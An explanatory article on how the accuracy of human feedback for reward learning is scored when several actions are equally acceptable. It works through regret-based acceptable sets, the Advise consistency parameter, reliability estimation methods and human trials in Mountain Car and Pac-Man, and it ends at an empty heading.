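# Measuring the quality of human feedback for reward learning when several actions are acceptable

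## Human feedback, reward learning and acceptable actions

Reward learning is a family of methods for training AI systems on human judgement, used for tasks whose goal nobody can write exactly in code. People approve or reject what the system does, choose the better of two outputs, or demonstrate the task themselves. A training algorithm then uses this feedback either to build a numerical score for behaviour or to train the system directly. The methods were first used with robots and video games and became widely known through language models, where they are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

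Poor feedback can spoil reward learning, so researchers try to measure its quality. They commonly compare each judgement with a reference answer and report the share that match. This is straightforward when every situation has one right answer, but many situations have several, and the score then depends on which one happens to be the reference.

### States, actions and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in some state s and takes an action a. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as an example. The state is the image on the screen (or the last few images), the actions are the moves available to the player's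 character, and the reward is the game score. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

The reward for a single step is a poor guide to whether the action was good, since an action that earns nothing now may lead to a large reward later. The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Here, that policy is always the best possible one. The regret of an action is the value of the best action in the state minus the action's own value, so it measures what the learner loses by taking that action once and acting perfectly from then on.

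"Acceptable" can be defined exactly in terms of regret. The acceptable set in a state contains the actions whose regret is at most a stated tolerance τ, meaning their value is within τ of the best. At τ = 0, it contains only the optimal actions. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) constructs sets of this form for medical treatment decisions, so that a program can offer a doctor several near-equivalent options instead of a single recommendation.

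Take a state with four possible actions:

| Action | Value Q | Regret | Acceptable at τ = 0 | Acceptable at τ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 10 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Up | 10 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Right | 9.5 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| Down | 0 | 10 | no | no |

Left and Up are equally good, Right is slightly worse, and Down is a disaster. The acceptable set is {Left, Up} at τ = 0 and {Left, Up, Right} at τ = 1.

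### Three kinds of feedback

In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, the environment supplies the rewards. Outside games, there is often no score to use as a reward, and Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) remark in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that writing a valid reward function can be as hard as solving the problem itself. People can still recognise good behaviour that they could neither specify nor perform. Zhang and colleagues compare them to a sports coach, whose comments help an athlete far more skilled than the coach.

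**Evaluative feedback** is a person's "right" or "wrong" on an action the learner has just taken. It is easy to give, but researchers have proposed several incompatible interpretations of it. The simplest treats the label as the reward itself. In one system that Zhang and colleagues describe, the trainer's button presses counted as +0.5 or −0.5 and silence as 0. The TAMER algorithm treats the label as an estimate of the action's long-run value. It fits a model to all the labels so far by minimising squared error, and the learner takes the action with the highest predicted label. The COACH algorithm treats the label as the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the learner would typically do in that state. Under this interpretation, a trainer may properly praise a move while it is new and stop once it has become a habit, so whether a label is correct depends on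 the learner's current policy as well as on the action.

A fourth reading skips rewards and values. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat "right" and "wrong" as direct statements about which actions are optimal. Their algorithm, Advise, needs one number about the teacher, the consistency C, which is the assumed probability that a "right" or "wrong" is correct. A teacher with C = 0.5 is no better than a coin and a teacher with C = 1 never errs. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels that an action has received in a state, the basic form of the rule gives the probability that the action is good as

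P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.7, one net "right" label gives a probability of 0.70, two give about 0.84 and three about 0.93. The algorithm multiplies these probabilities by those of the learner's own policy and rescales the products to sum to one, so both the person's advice and the learner's experience affect the choice. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) finds that this approach has generally performed better than converting labels into rewards or values.

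Some interfaces let people express doubt. In *FRESH* (2020), a method for training on binary "good" and "bad" labels, the person can also answer "not sure" or skip the question. Most interfaces do not offer these options, and one with only two buttons gives a person no way to mark an action as acceptable but slightly worse than another.

**Comparison labels** record which of two actions, trajectories or responses a person thinks is better. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a short clip of a robot moving. Metz and colleagues note that comparisons have become so common that many people use "RLHF" to mean only learning from comparisons. Much of the deep-learning work goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the one they preferred. According to Zhang and colleagues,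 the method could work with feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions.

To get from choices to rewards one needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability of preferring a to b is the logistic function of their reward difference:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

For clips, r is the sum of the rewards along the clip. The model is deliberately probabilistic. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023), a paper on personalising robots, notes that the formula allows for inconsistent human preferences and does not require perfectly rational choices. Training adjusts a reward model, usually a neural network that scores actions or responses, to make the choices people made as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the cross-entropy between the predicted and recorded choices. Ordinary reinforcement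 learning then trains a policy to obtain high scores from the reward model.

With the four action values from the table as r, the formula gives Left a probability of exactly 0.5 of being chosen over Up, 0.62 over Right and 0.99995 over Down. A person who fits the model perfectly will therefore still choose Right, the slightly worse action, in 38 out of 100 comparisons with Left. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so comparisons can never reveal a constant added to every reward. Multiplying every value by ten, however, would raise the probability of choosing Left over Right to 0.993. The size of a reward difference in this model therefore represents how reliably people choose the better option, and if people cannot perceive the difference between two actions, the model has to give them nearly equal rewards.

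A separate reward model is optional. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how well the policy fits a label by how probable the policy makes the preferred trajectory relative to the rejected one. *RoDiF* (2026), which fine-tunes robot-control policies, also splits the comparison of two trajectories into one comparison per time step, assuming that each step of the preferred trajectory is likely better than the matching step of the other. This saves a great deal of labelling, but the assumption is doubtful where several actions are acceptable. Two runs may differ at twenty steps and both act well at nineteen of them. The person may have chosen between them because of the twentieth, but the policy still learns to avoid the rejected run's nineteen good actions.

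**Demonstrations** are examples of a person performing the task, recorded as pairs of a state and the action the person took there. Behavioural cloning treats learning from them as an ordinary prediction problem and trains a policy to output the person's action from the state. Zhang and colleagues describe a team that recorded a forest trail with cameras mounted on a hiker, labelled the images with the hiker's walking direction, and used them to train a small drone to fly down the trail. A known weakness of this method is that small errors carry the learner into states the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to copy and makes more errors. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated actions are best, then trains a policy on it. This takes more computation, because most versions solve a full reinforcement learning problem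 at every round, but the resulting policies often perform better in unfamiliar states.

A demonstration gives information about the action the person took but very little about the others. For example, when someone goes Left in the four-action state, that choice doesn't show whether Up would have been a mistake.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all this feedback as choices a person makes from a set of options, where higher reward makes an option more likely to be chosen. A comparison is a choice between two options, while a demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done. On this view, the meaning of feedback depends on the alternatives, and an option the person passed over is not necessarily bad.

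### Why several actions can be acceptable

A state can have several acceptable actions for three reasons, all of which arise when a household robot puts away a clean mug. The robot can go round either side of the table, and the two routes are equally long. It can set the mug down in the middle of the shelf or a centimetre to the left, and one position may be better by an amount nobody would notice. It can also put the mug in the cupboard that one member of the household prefers or in the one that another prefers.

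Actions often have exactly equal value in tasks with symmetries, as with the two ways round the table. In the grid-world puzzle FrozenLake, one of the environments in which Tang and colleagues tested their method, several paths reach the goal in the same number of steps. In *Action Priors for Large Action Spaces in Robotics* (2021), the researchers likewise expected large sets of optimal actions because "there are many equivalent ways of picking and placing objects". These sets were hard to find in practice because the learned policies were noisy. Actions of equal value came out with slightly different estimates, and recovering the full set would have taken a carefully chosen threshold for each model. The researchers instead used one action per task and broke ties at random, so a reference answer produced this way may be an arbitrary choice among several correct ones.

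When the differences between actions are real but too small to matter, someone has to decide how large a difference to accept. Tang and colleagues give the example of drug doses that do about equally well at keeping a patient alive. They object to using the same margin τ in every state, because a loss that is minor for a healthy patient could be devastating to a sick one, and they prefer a margin proportional to the best value available. In the four-action state, a 5% margin only just admits Right, since 95% of 10 is 9.5. They also show that if a policy may choose any action with regret up to τ in every state, its total loss can reach τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, that ceiling is 10, the full value of the example state. A policy that only occasionally chooses a worse action will lose far less than this worst case, but showing that an action is acceptable once doesn't show that it is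 acceptable to make such choices repeatedly.

When people value different things, no choice of τ will solve the problem, because there is no longer a single Q to measure from. The best action for one person may lie outside another's acceptable set. The two people who disagree about the mug may both hold firm and consistent views. Metz and colleagues add that a true reward function might not exist for subjective judgements, such as those about aesthetics.

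Language models are often in this situation. The state is the user's request, the action is the whole reply, and the number of good replies may be enormous. One request studied in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is "Write a metaphor about time". Most of the answers collected from 25 models call time a river and a smaller group call it a weaver. Both are acceptable, as are many other metaphors. Such requests are common. In the same study, a language model sorted a filtered set of real chatbot queries (short, in English, one turn long) and classified 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed, a ratio of about three to one.

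Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge each of 500 pairs of replies to open-ended requests. The judges often disagreed about which reply was better, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over the available answers. Different replies often had similar average ratings. The vote count for an evenly split pair would look the same whether the judges thought the replies equally good and picked more or less at random, or half firmly preferred one reply and half the other.

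Whether feedback is correct depends on which actions count as good. Suppose the learner goes Up in the four-action state and a person approves. Griffith and colleagues define consistency as agreement with the optimal policy, and assume that the person has one optimal action in mind. If that action is Left, the approval is a mistake. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, define the same quantity C as the probability that a good action receives approval and a bad one disapproval. By that definition the approval is correct, since Up is as good as any action available. If the learner goes Right and the person approves, the label is wrong at τ = 0 and correct at τ = 1. A report that a person's feedback is 80% correct is therefore ambiguous unless it states which actions count as good.

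## Proportion correct and the reference answer it assumes

The usual score for evaluative feedback, the proportion correct, requires a rule for whether each action should have been labeled "right" or "wrong". Under the single-reference score, one action per state should be labeled "right" and all others "wrong". Under the set-based score, every action in the acceptable set should be labeled "right". The two scores are identical in states where that set contains one action, but they can rank the same teachers differently where it contains several.

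In the four-action state from earlier, Left and Up are worth 10, Right is worth 9.5 and Down is worth 0. The learner tries each action equally often in front of three teachers. Teacher A approves Left and Up, Teacher B approves only Left, and Teacher C approves everything.

| Teacher | Reference: Left only | Reference: Up only | Optimal set (τ = 0) | Acceptable set at τ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
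| A (approves Left, Up) | 75% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| B (approves Left) | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| C (approves everything) | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

Teacher B ranks first if only Left counts as correct, and Teacher A ranks first if Up also counts. At τ = 1, Teachers A and C tie, even though A's only error is rejecting an action worth 9.5 and C's is approving an action worth nothing.

Left and Up are equally good, so a program that builds the reference might choose either. If it chooses Up, Teacher B's score falls from 100% to 50%, with no change in the teacher or the task. Averaged over the two possible references, B scores 75%, the same as A.

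If k of the n actions in a state are acceptable and the learner tries all n equally often, a teacher who approves exactly the acceptable ones scores 1 − (k − 1)/n against a single reference. With six acceptable actions out of ten, that is 50%. The score is even lower when people suggest actions instead of judging them. A person who always suggests an acceptable action, and suggests each of the k equally often, matches the reference only 1/k of the time. In the four-action state with k = 2, perfect judging scores 75% and perfect suggesting scores 50%.

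The set-based score also has a difficulty, because someone has to choose τ. Teacher A scores 100% at τ = 0 but 75% at τ = 1, because A refused to approve Right. If the instructions were to approve only the best actions, that refusal was correct. The scoring tolerance should match the one the teacher was asked to apply.

### Base rates and the two kinds of error

The percentages in the table assume that every action comes up equally often, which stops being true once the learner begins to learn. Suppose it now goes Left 45 times in 100, Up 45 times, and Right and Down 5 times each. Against the optimal set, Teacher C's score rises from 50% to 90% and Teacher B's falls from 75% to 55%, though both behave as before. A person who approves everything scores the percentage of labelled actions that were acceptable, so late in training, someone who has stopped watching and approves every action can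 look like an excellent teacher.

Two separate rates remove most of this effect. The wrongful approval rate w is the share of unacceptable actions that the teacher approves, and the wrongful rejection rate r is the share of acceptable actions that the teacher rejects. If p is the share of labelled actions that are acceptable, then

proportion correct = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − w).

Against the optimal set, Teacher A has r = 0 and w = 0, Teacher B has r = 50% and w = 0, and Teacher C has r = 0 and w = 100%. These values are the same for the untrained and trained learners; only p differs. They can still change if the learner changes how often it takes each acceptable action. If it went Left eight times for every time it went Up, B's wrongful rejection rate would fall to 11%, because the learner would rarely take the action B wrongly rejects.

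### A trial with human advisers

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) scored the accuracy of real people's feedback. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning helped a program with Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. At each step the car can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. Ten of the students approved or disapproved of the car's last action, and the other ten suggested left or right for its next one. They had half a second per step to respond, though they could adjust this limit, and they could also give no feedback.

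Bignold and colleagues picked this problem because they had a known policy to score against. The policy is to accelerate in the direction of travel, or in either direction when the car is stationary, so there is one correct action in almost every state and two at zero velocity. They treat this policy as optimal. They did not measure regret, so a student who approved a moment of harmless coasting got the same mark as one who approved braking at the worst possible time.

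Suggestions were about twice as accurate as approvals and disapprovals, and their accuracy varied less from person to person. Each group had only ten people, but the difference was large enough relative to the spread to give a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Bignold and colleagues think delay is the likely cause. An untrained learner keeps changing its action, so a late approval often applies to a different action from the one the participant meant. A late suggestion to go right is usually still good advice, because the correct direction is mostly the same in neighbouring states. Consistent with this explanation, wrong suggestions clustered in the middle of the valley, where the correct direction changes, while wrong approvals and disapprovals showed no obvious pattern across the states.

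Base rates may also explain some of the gap. On average, 66% of the evaluations were approvals, and at least one student approved every action. Suppose the untrained car picks evenly among its three actions, one of which matches the rule. A student who approves 66% of actions at random would then be correct about 45% of the time, and one who approves everything would be correct 33% of the time. A student who suggests left or right at random would be correct 50% of the time. The difference between 45% and 50% is small compared with the twofold gap, so delay probably matters more, but anyone comparing accuracy across types of feedback needs to know the chance level for each.

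Researchers also use accuracy scores to simulate teachers. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) simulated users giving advice for Mountain Car by starting with optimal advice and degrading it with an accuracy score, an availability score and limits on knowledge. This makes it easy to test many conditions, but it fixes the pattern of mistakes in advance. Teacher A scores 75% against "Left only" because she approves Up every time, whereas a simulated user with 75% accuracy would make scattered mistakes, including some on Down.

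### Consistency in the Advise algorithm

Griffith and colleagues' Advise algorithm builds a score of this kind into the learner as the consistency C. It treats feedback as a noisy channel, in which the person knows the right answer but noise corrupts the message with probability 1 − C.

Suppose that an action has received u "right" labels and v "wrong" labels. If the action is optimal, each "right" had probability C and each "wrong" had probability 1 − C, so the probability of the labels is proportional to C^u (1 − C)^v. If the action is not optimal, the probabilities swap and give (1 − C)^u C^v. With even odds on the two possibilities beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

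P(optimal) = C^u (1 − C)^v / (C^u (1 − C)^v + (1 − C)^u C^v).

Dividing the top and bottom by C^v (1 − C)^v leaves the basic rule from the previous section, C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), with Δ = u − v.

The formula uses only the difference between an action's approvals and rejections, so three approvals and no rejections count the same as ten approvals and seven rejections. Labels on other actions do not enter the formula, so any number of actions in a state can come out as probably optimal. This is the general form of the model.

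The version that Griffith and colleagues used in their experiments adds an assumption. They accept that several actions may be optimal in a state, but assume that the person knows only one of them and intends to communicate that one. If action a is the only optimal action, then approvals of a are correct and approvals of anything else are mistakes. Multiplying the probabilities of all the labels in the state, and cancelling the factors common to every action, gives

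P(a is the optimal action) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions).

The values must then be rescaled to sum to one. An equivalent but simpler method is to give each action the weight (C/(1 − C))^Δ and divide by the sum of the weights. At C = 0.8 the weight is 4^Δ, so each net approval multiplies it by four.

Now let Teacher A give three approvals to Left, two to Up, and two rejections each to Right and Down. With C = 0.8, the two versions of the model give these probabilities:

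| Action | Δ | General form | One-action form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | +3 | 0.985 | 0.799 |
| Up | +2 | 0.941 | 0.200 |
| Right | −2 | 0.059 | 0.001 |
| Down | −2 | 0.059 | 0.001 |

In the general form, Left and Up are both almost certainly good, but in the one-action form, Left is four times as probable as Up. The teacher approved both actions every time she saw them and doesn't prefer either. Left is more probable in the one-action form only because she approved it one more time than Up.

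Collecting more labels can make this worse. Suppose that Left and Up each receive 50 labels from a teacher who considers both optimal and errs 20% of the time. Each action's Δ will be near 30, so the general form gives each a probability near 1 of being optimal. The two totals will typically differ by about 8 by chance, and the one-action form converts that difference into odds of 4⁸, or about 65,000 to 1, in favour of whichever action happens to be ahead. The learner's own behaviour can also create a false preference, since an action it takes more often collects more approvals even from a teacher who never errs. In this state the false preference doesn't hurt the learner's performance, because Left is as good as Up, though it will affect estimates of the teacher's reliability. Experiments are needed to determine whether it hurts performance over a whole task with several good strategies.

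A good reason to assume a single optimal action anyway is that each label rules out more, since n actions have 2^n possible sets of optimal actions but only n possible single ones. After a single approval of Left, the one-action form gives Left 0.57 and the others 0.14 each. The general form gives Left 0.8 and the others 0.5 each, which become 0.35 and 0.22 when the learner rescales them to choose an action. The one-action form is correct and learns faster for Teacher B, who has one action in mind, but it is the wrong model for Teacher A.

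Griffith and colleagues did not encounter a case like Teacher A, because they adjusted their tasks to fit the assumption. Their main experiments used small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher built from hand-labelled optimal actions. When a state had several optimal actions, they kept one as the reference and subtracted 10 points from the environment's reward for each of the others. Pac-Man deducts 1 point per time step, so a move that had been as good as the reference became as bad as ten wasted steps. For a larger version of Frogger, they built the teacher automatically by running a learning algorithm 500 times, for 50,000 episodes each, and taking the highest-valued action in each of 33,360 states. Small estimation errors would break any tie between equally good actions.

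Advise also needs a value for C before it starts. In one experiment, the simulated teacher labelled half of the learner's actions with a true consistency of 0.8, and the researchers set C to 1.0, 0.8 or 0.55. At 0.55, the learner did little better than with no feedback. The overestimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, but the researchers warn that overestimating can lead to a worse final policy, particularly when feedback is rare. They recommend using the closest overestimate available.

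Estimating C from a single-reference score is therefore risky. Teacher A makes no errors when judged against the optimal set, but scores 75% against "Left only". At C = 0.75, each of her labels multiplies the odds by three, although a teacher who never errs should be trusted far more. The noise model also assumes that mistakes are random, so that repeated labels average them out. A's supposed mistakes are all on Up, so collecting more labels from her would repeat them.

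Using one number for both kinds of error causes a further distortion. Suppose a lenient teacher wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable actions and wrongly approves 40% of unacceptable ones. If half of the labelled actions are acceptable, this teacher's proportion correct is 75%, and Advise with C = 0.75 multiplies the odds by 3 for an approval and divides them by 3 for a rejection. The correct factors are 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 for an approval and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for a rejection, so the algorithm gives too much weight to the teacher's approvals and too little to the rarer rejections. People who approve as readily as the students in the Mountain Car trial could easily have similarly uneven error rates.

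### Estimating reliability without a reference answer

Griffith and colleagues left the estimation of C to future work. C can't be estimated from labels alone, because a reliable teacher who approves Left when it is good produces the same labels as a teacher who always gives the opposite of the truth when Left is bad. Telling the two apart requires other information, which later methods mostly take from the rewards the learner receives.

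Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate a separate C for each trainer with expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between guessing the hidden facts and updating the estimate. The hidden fact here is whether an action is optimal. From the current C, the labels and the learner's own policy, the algorithm computes the probability P₁ that the action is optimal and the probability P₀ that it is not. If the trainer has approved the action h⁺ times and rejected it h⁻ times, the new estimate is

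C = (P₁h⁺ + P₀h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻).

An approval counts as correct in proportion to the probability that the action is optimal, and a rejection in proportion to the probability that it isn't. The algorithm repeats the two steps, then averages the results over the state-action pairs that the learner visits, giving more weight to pairs with more labels and larger learned values.

The method takes its probabilities from the one-action form of Advise, so it also assumes that only one action is correct. Starting from C = 0.8 and a learner with no preference of its own, one update on Teacher A's labels from the worked example gives estimates of 0.80 for her labels on Left, 0.20 for those on Up, and almost 1 for those on Right and Down. An estimate of 0.20 means that she usually gives the opposite of the correct label, yet she received it for approving an optimal action twice. The unweighted average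 of the four estimates is 0.75, the same as her single-reference score. The method reproduces the penalty without being given a reference answer because it assumes that one exists.

Yamagata and colleagues simulated eight trainers in a small Pac-Man game, with true consistencies (C) spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer labelled about a fifth of the actions. The estimates converged to the true values, and the learner did better than one that assumed C = 0.8 for every trainer. A trainer with C = 0.2 was about as useful as one with C = 0.8, because the algorithm learned to invert that trainer's labels. This is a good result for trainers who differ only in how often they err, but the experiment included none who differed in which good actions they approved.

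Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), from the same university, present a later version in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They place the method in a line of work on crowds of annotators that goes back to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which estimated the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each trainer's C instead of a single estimate, so it can represent the uncertainty about a trainer who has given few labels. Each trainer starts with a prior equivalent to 100 checked labels, 90 of them correct. Each new label adds a fraction to the correct count and the remainder to the incorrect count, depending on the probability that the labelled action is optimal.

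When C was assumed to be 0.8 but was actually 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, learners that estimated C did well and those that kept the assumed value did poorly. When C was actually 0.8, the learner without estimation did best, so a reliable measurement of C is still useful. The algorithm again assumes that each state has exactly one optimal action. When two actions are equally good, raising the probability of one therefore lowers that of the other.

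Erskine and colleagues also use these probabilities to decide which actions to show to the trainers, so the assumption affects which labels the algorithm requests. It requests them where it is most uncertain whether an action is the optimal one. Its uncertainty measure runs from 0 to 1 and peaks when an action's probability equals 1/n. If Left and Up each have a probability of 0.5 in a four-action state, each has an uncertainty of about 0.81, and the algorithm could keep requesting labels about a choice that makes no difference. The researchers offer a similar explanation for why choosing queries by uncertainty gave little advantage over choosing them at random in environments with many good solutions.

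Their evidence for this is suggestive. They scored learning by the area under the learning curve, where higher is better. In the Taxi game, which has many workable routes, random queries scored 209.19 and uncertainty-based queries 209.75. On the most constrained of four FrozenLake maps, a maze, the scores were 19.12 and 26.40. But uncertainty-based queries helped more on the open map with several solutions (32.88 to 34.76) than on the easiest constrained map (38.30 to 38.59), so the number of good routes can't fully explain the results. All the feedback was simulated.

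A single C per person also hides variation between situations, since someone can be reliable in most states and consistently wrong in a few. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz) gives the example of a teacher who does not understand the joint limits of a robot arm and gives bad feedback only near those limits. For every labelled action, the paper's algorithm, REPaIR, records the highest total reward of any episode in which that label occurred. It then rescales these records so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The rescaled value is the algorithm's trust in an approval, and one minus that value is its trust in a rejection. REPaIR keeps labels with high trust, reverses those with very low trust and discards the rest.

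This procedure does not need a single right action. Suppose that the best returns recorded in the four-action state equal the action values: 10 after Left and Up, 9.5 after Right and 0 after Down. Approvals of Left, Up, Right and Down then have trust 1, 1, 0.95 and 0. When Kessler Faulkner and colleagues combined REPaIR with the general form of Advise, they kept labels with trust of at least 0.35 and reversed those at 0.05 or below. With those thresholds, REPaIR would reverse B's rejection of Up, both A's and B's rejections of Right, and C's approval of Down. All three teachers' labels would then approve Left, Up and Right, which is the acceptable set at τ = 1, and reject Down. The thresholds act as a tolerance, though the researchers set them separately for each task and algorithm and not based on how much regret is acceptable.

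Their simulated task had several right actions. The learner had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, and perfect feedback approved adding an object to either bin that was still short. The researchers varied the share of states with correct feedback from 0 to 100% and compared REPaIR with ten fixed settings of C. Adding REPaIR to Advise matched or beat most of the fixed settings at every level of feedback quality, but did significantly worse than three of them when feedback was perfect. Adding it to two versions of TAMER did worse than half or more of the fixed trust settings when feedback was perfect. The researchers also tested REPaIR on a real robot arm learning to grasp a cup, with feedback from a faulty object detector. The average was higher with REPaIR, but with only five runs per method the difference was not significant (p = 0.44).

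REPaIR does not need a reference answer, but it does need a correct reward function to check the labels against. People are usually asked for feedback because nobody can write that function, and in those cases REPaIR has nothing to check the labels against. It also rates each label by the best episode that contained it, so a poor action can be trusted because a good episode succeeded in spite of it. Early in training, even the best episode may be a bad one.

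Scherf, Turan and Koert, in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the same check to suggested actions and combine it with two other signs of unreliability. One is inconsistency. Their algorithm, LUNAA, stores up to ten of the most recent suggestions for each state and computes

consistency = max(0, (share of suggestions naming this action − 0.5) / 0.5).

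A person who suggests Left ten times out of ten gets a consistency of 1. One who suggests Left five times and Up five times gets 0 for both actions, whereas a single-reference score would still count half of these suggestions as correct. The check against returns would give both suggestions full trust once the learner had seen their results, but the algorithm takes the lowest of its indicators as its overall trust. It rejects advice with a probability of at least one minus that trust, so it would reject every suggestion from this person. The formula also gives a consistency of 1 to a person who makes the same wrong suggestion every time. In a simulated grid world where the bad advice never varied, the two indicators together gave no detectable advantage over a method that reduced its trust in advice over time.

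Scherf and colleagues' experiments with 28 people support the idea that reliability varies by state. The participants advised a robot that sorted objects into boxes by weight, which they could not feel. In the first two experiments, the objects and boxes had misleading colours. People gave mostly good advice about the general routine, such as going to an object and then grasping it, but a much higher proportion of their advice about which box to use was wrong. A single C for the whole task would have averaged the two rates, understating reliability for the routine and overstating it for the choice of box.

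The remaining indicator in LUNAA is hesitation, which the researchers measured from response times and facial movements. Response times were more informative. In the third experiment, people took a median of 2.56 seconds to choose a box for an unfamiliar object, when they had reason to be unsure, and 1.17 seconds for a familiar one. But a person might also pause when two options look equally good, and a measure based on response time would count that pause as doubt too.

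## Teachers who approve one good strategy or all of them

An experimenter can also measure the quality of feedback by its results, training a learner on each teacher's labels and ranking the teachers by how well their learners perform. This ranking does not depend on a list of right answers, so the experimenter can use it to check whether the teachers with the most correct labels also teach best.

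### People and a simulated teacher in Pac-Man

Cederborg and colleagues used this measure to compare 26 volunteers with a simulated teacher on two small Pac-Man boards. The player gains 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for eating them all, and loses 1 point per time step and 500 if the ghost catches him. Griffith and colleagues had penalised extra optimal moves in their games so that each state had only one. Cederborg's version has no such penalty, so a player can win in several ways.

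The researchers recorded themselves playing until they won or died. The volunteers watched the videos and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Everyone judged the same moves, so no teacher could do better by seeing more useful situations.

The simulated teacher also judged these moves. The researchers built it by running Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience, until it produced a policy that always won. The teacher approved a move if this policy would have made it and rejected it otherwise. It gave no feedback on moves that had not come up during its own training.

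A new Q-learning program then received one teacher's labels and played 1,000 games, using the general form of Advise with C = 0.7. The researchers defined the quality of the labels as the program's average score over those games. This average is higher when the program learns quickly. The final score would be a poor measure of the labels because the program eventually masters these boards even without a teacher.

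| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, open instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The simulated teacher raised the score by 18 points on each board, while people with open instructions raised it by 36 and 59. The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to beat the volunteers. The 95% confidence intervals for these two sources extend at most about 5 points either side, but the researchers computed them by treating 30 training runs per volunteer as independent samples, so the intervals understate how much the result might change with different people. The study also used only one simulated teacher, built from one winning policy.

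From the labels, the researchers found that the simulated teacher had rejected moves from a winning strategy other than its own. Its labels were still useful because, in the most dangerous situations, it approved the only move that escapes the ghost. Cederborg and colleagues conjecture that the volunteers taught better because they approved several good strategies. If this is correct, a single-reference score based on the simulated teacher's policy would rank these teachers in the wrong order.

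Under the Advise formula, such a rejection could do harm. With C = 0.7, one rejection lowers the probability that a move is good from 0.5 to 0.3, and three lower it to 0.07. An unjudged move stays at 0.5. The learner is therefore less likely to try a rejected winning move than an unjudged move that leads to the ghost, until its own experience corrects this.

The experiment could not confirm the conjecture, because it had no teacher that differed from the simulated one only by approving every winning move. The volunteers also labelled different moves and made different mistakes. In *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people were guiding the learner towards a strategy that was easier to learn.

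### What silence means

The volunteers were silent about 30% of the time. Cederborg and colleagues took the labels from the open instructions and tried different interpretations of the silences. The learner performed better on both boards when it counted silence as approval.

This doesn't prove that the volunteers meant to approve the moves they left unlabelled. The moves in the videos came from people who sometimes won, while a random player almost always dies, so an unlabelled move was probably fairly good. The researchers checked this by training the learner on two artificial sets of labels, one approving every move in the videos and the other rejecting every move. The approving set worked significantly better, so at least some of the benefit probably came from the quality of the play in the videos.

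The researchers also tried to change what silence meant. After the open instructions, they split the volunteers into two groups of 13 and showed them mirror images of the same videos. They told one group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean he had made no mistake, and the other that he would take it to mean he could have done better. The first group's labels became about as useful as the simulated teacher's, while the second group's stayed almost as good as before. Even with the second group's labels, the learner did better if it counted silence as approval, although that group had been told it wouldn't.

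Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people naturally use silence as approval and that trying to change this makes their feedback worse. This does not explain why the instruction that matched the natural habit did the most damage. Practice or boredom cannot explain the difference between the groups either, because both gave these labels at the same stage of the session.

The instructions may explain the first group's lower score. That group was told to reject a move whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and to approve it only when sure that it was the best one. The second group was told to approve reasonably good play and reject only serious mistakes. The instructions thus changed both the meaning of silence and the tolerance τ, which was close to zero for the first group and larger for the second. If this led the first group to reject more acceptable moves, its lower score would fit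 the conjecture about the simulated teacher. The first group may also have just approved fewer moves.

A learner could instead work out each teacher's habits. Sahni and colleagues describe I-SABL, a 2014 algorithm by Robert Loftin and colleagues that uses a teacher's feedback to infer whether they prefer to comment or stay silent. In two user studies on a simple task, it outperformed two leading algorithms of the time.

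### Four simulated teachers

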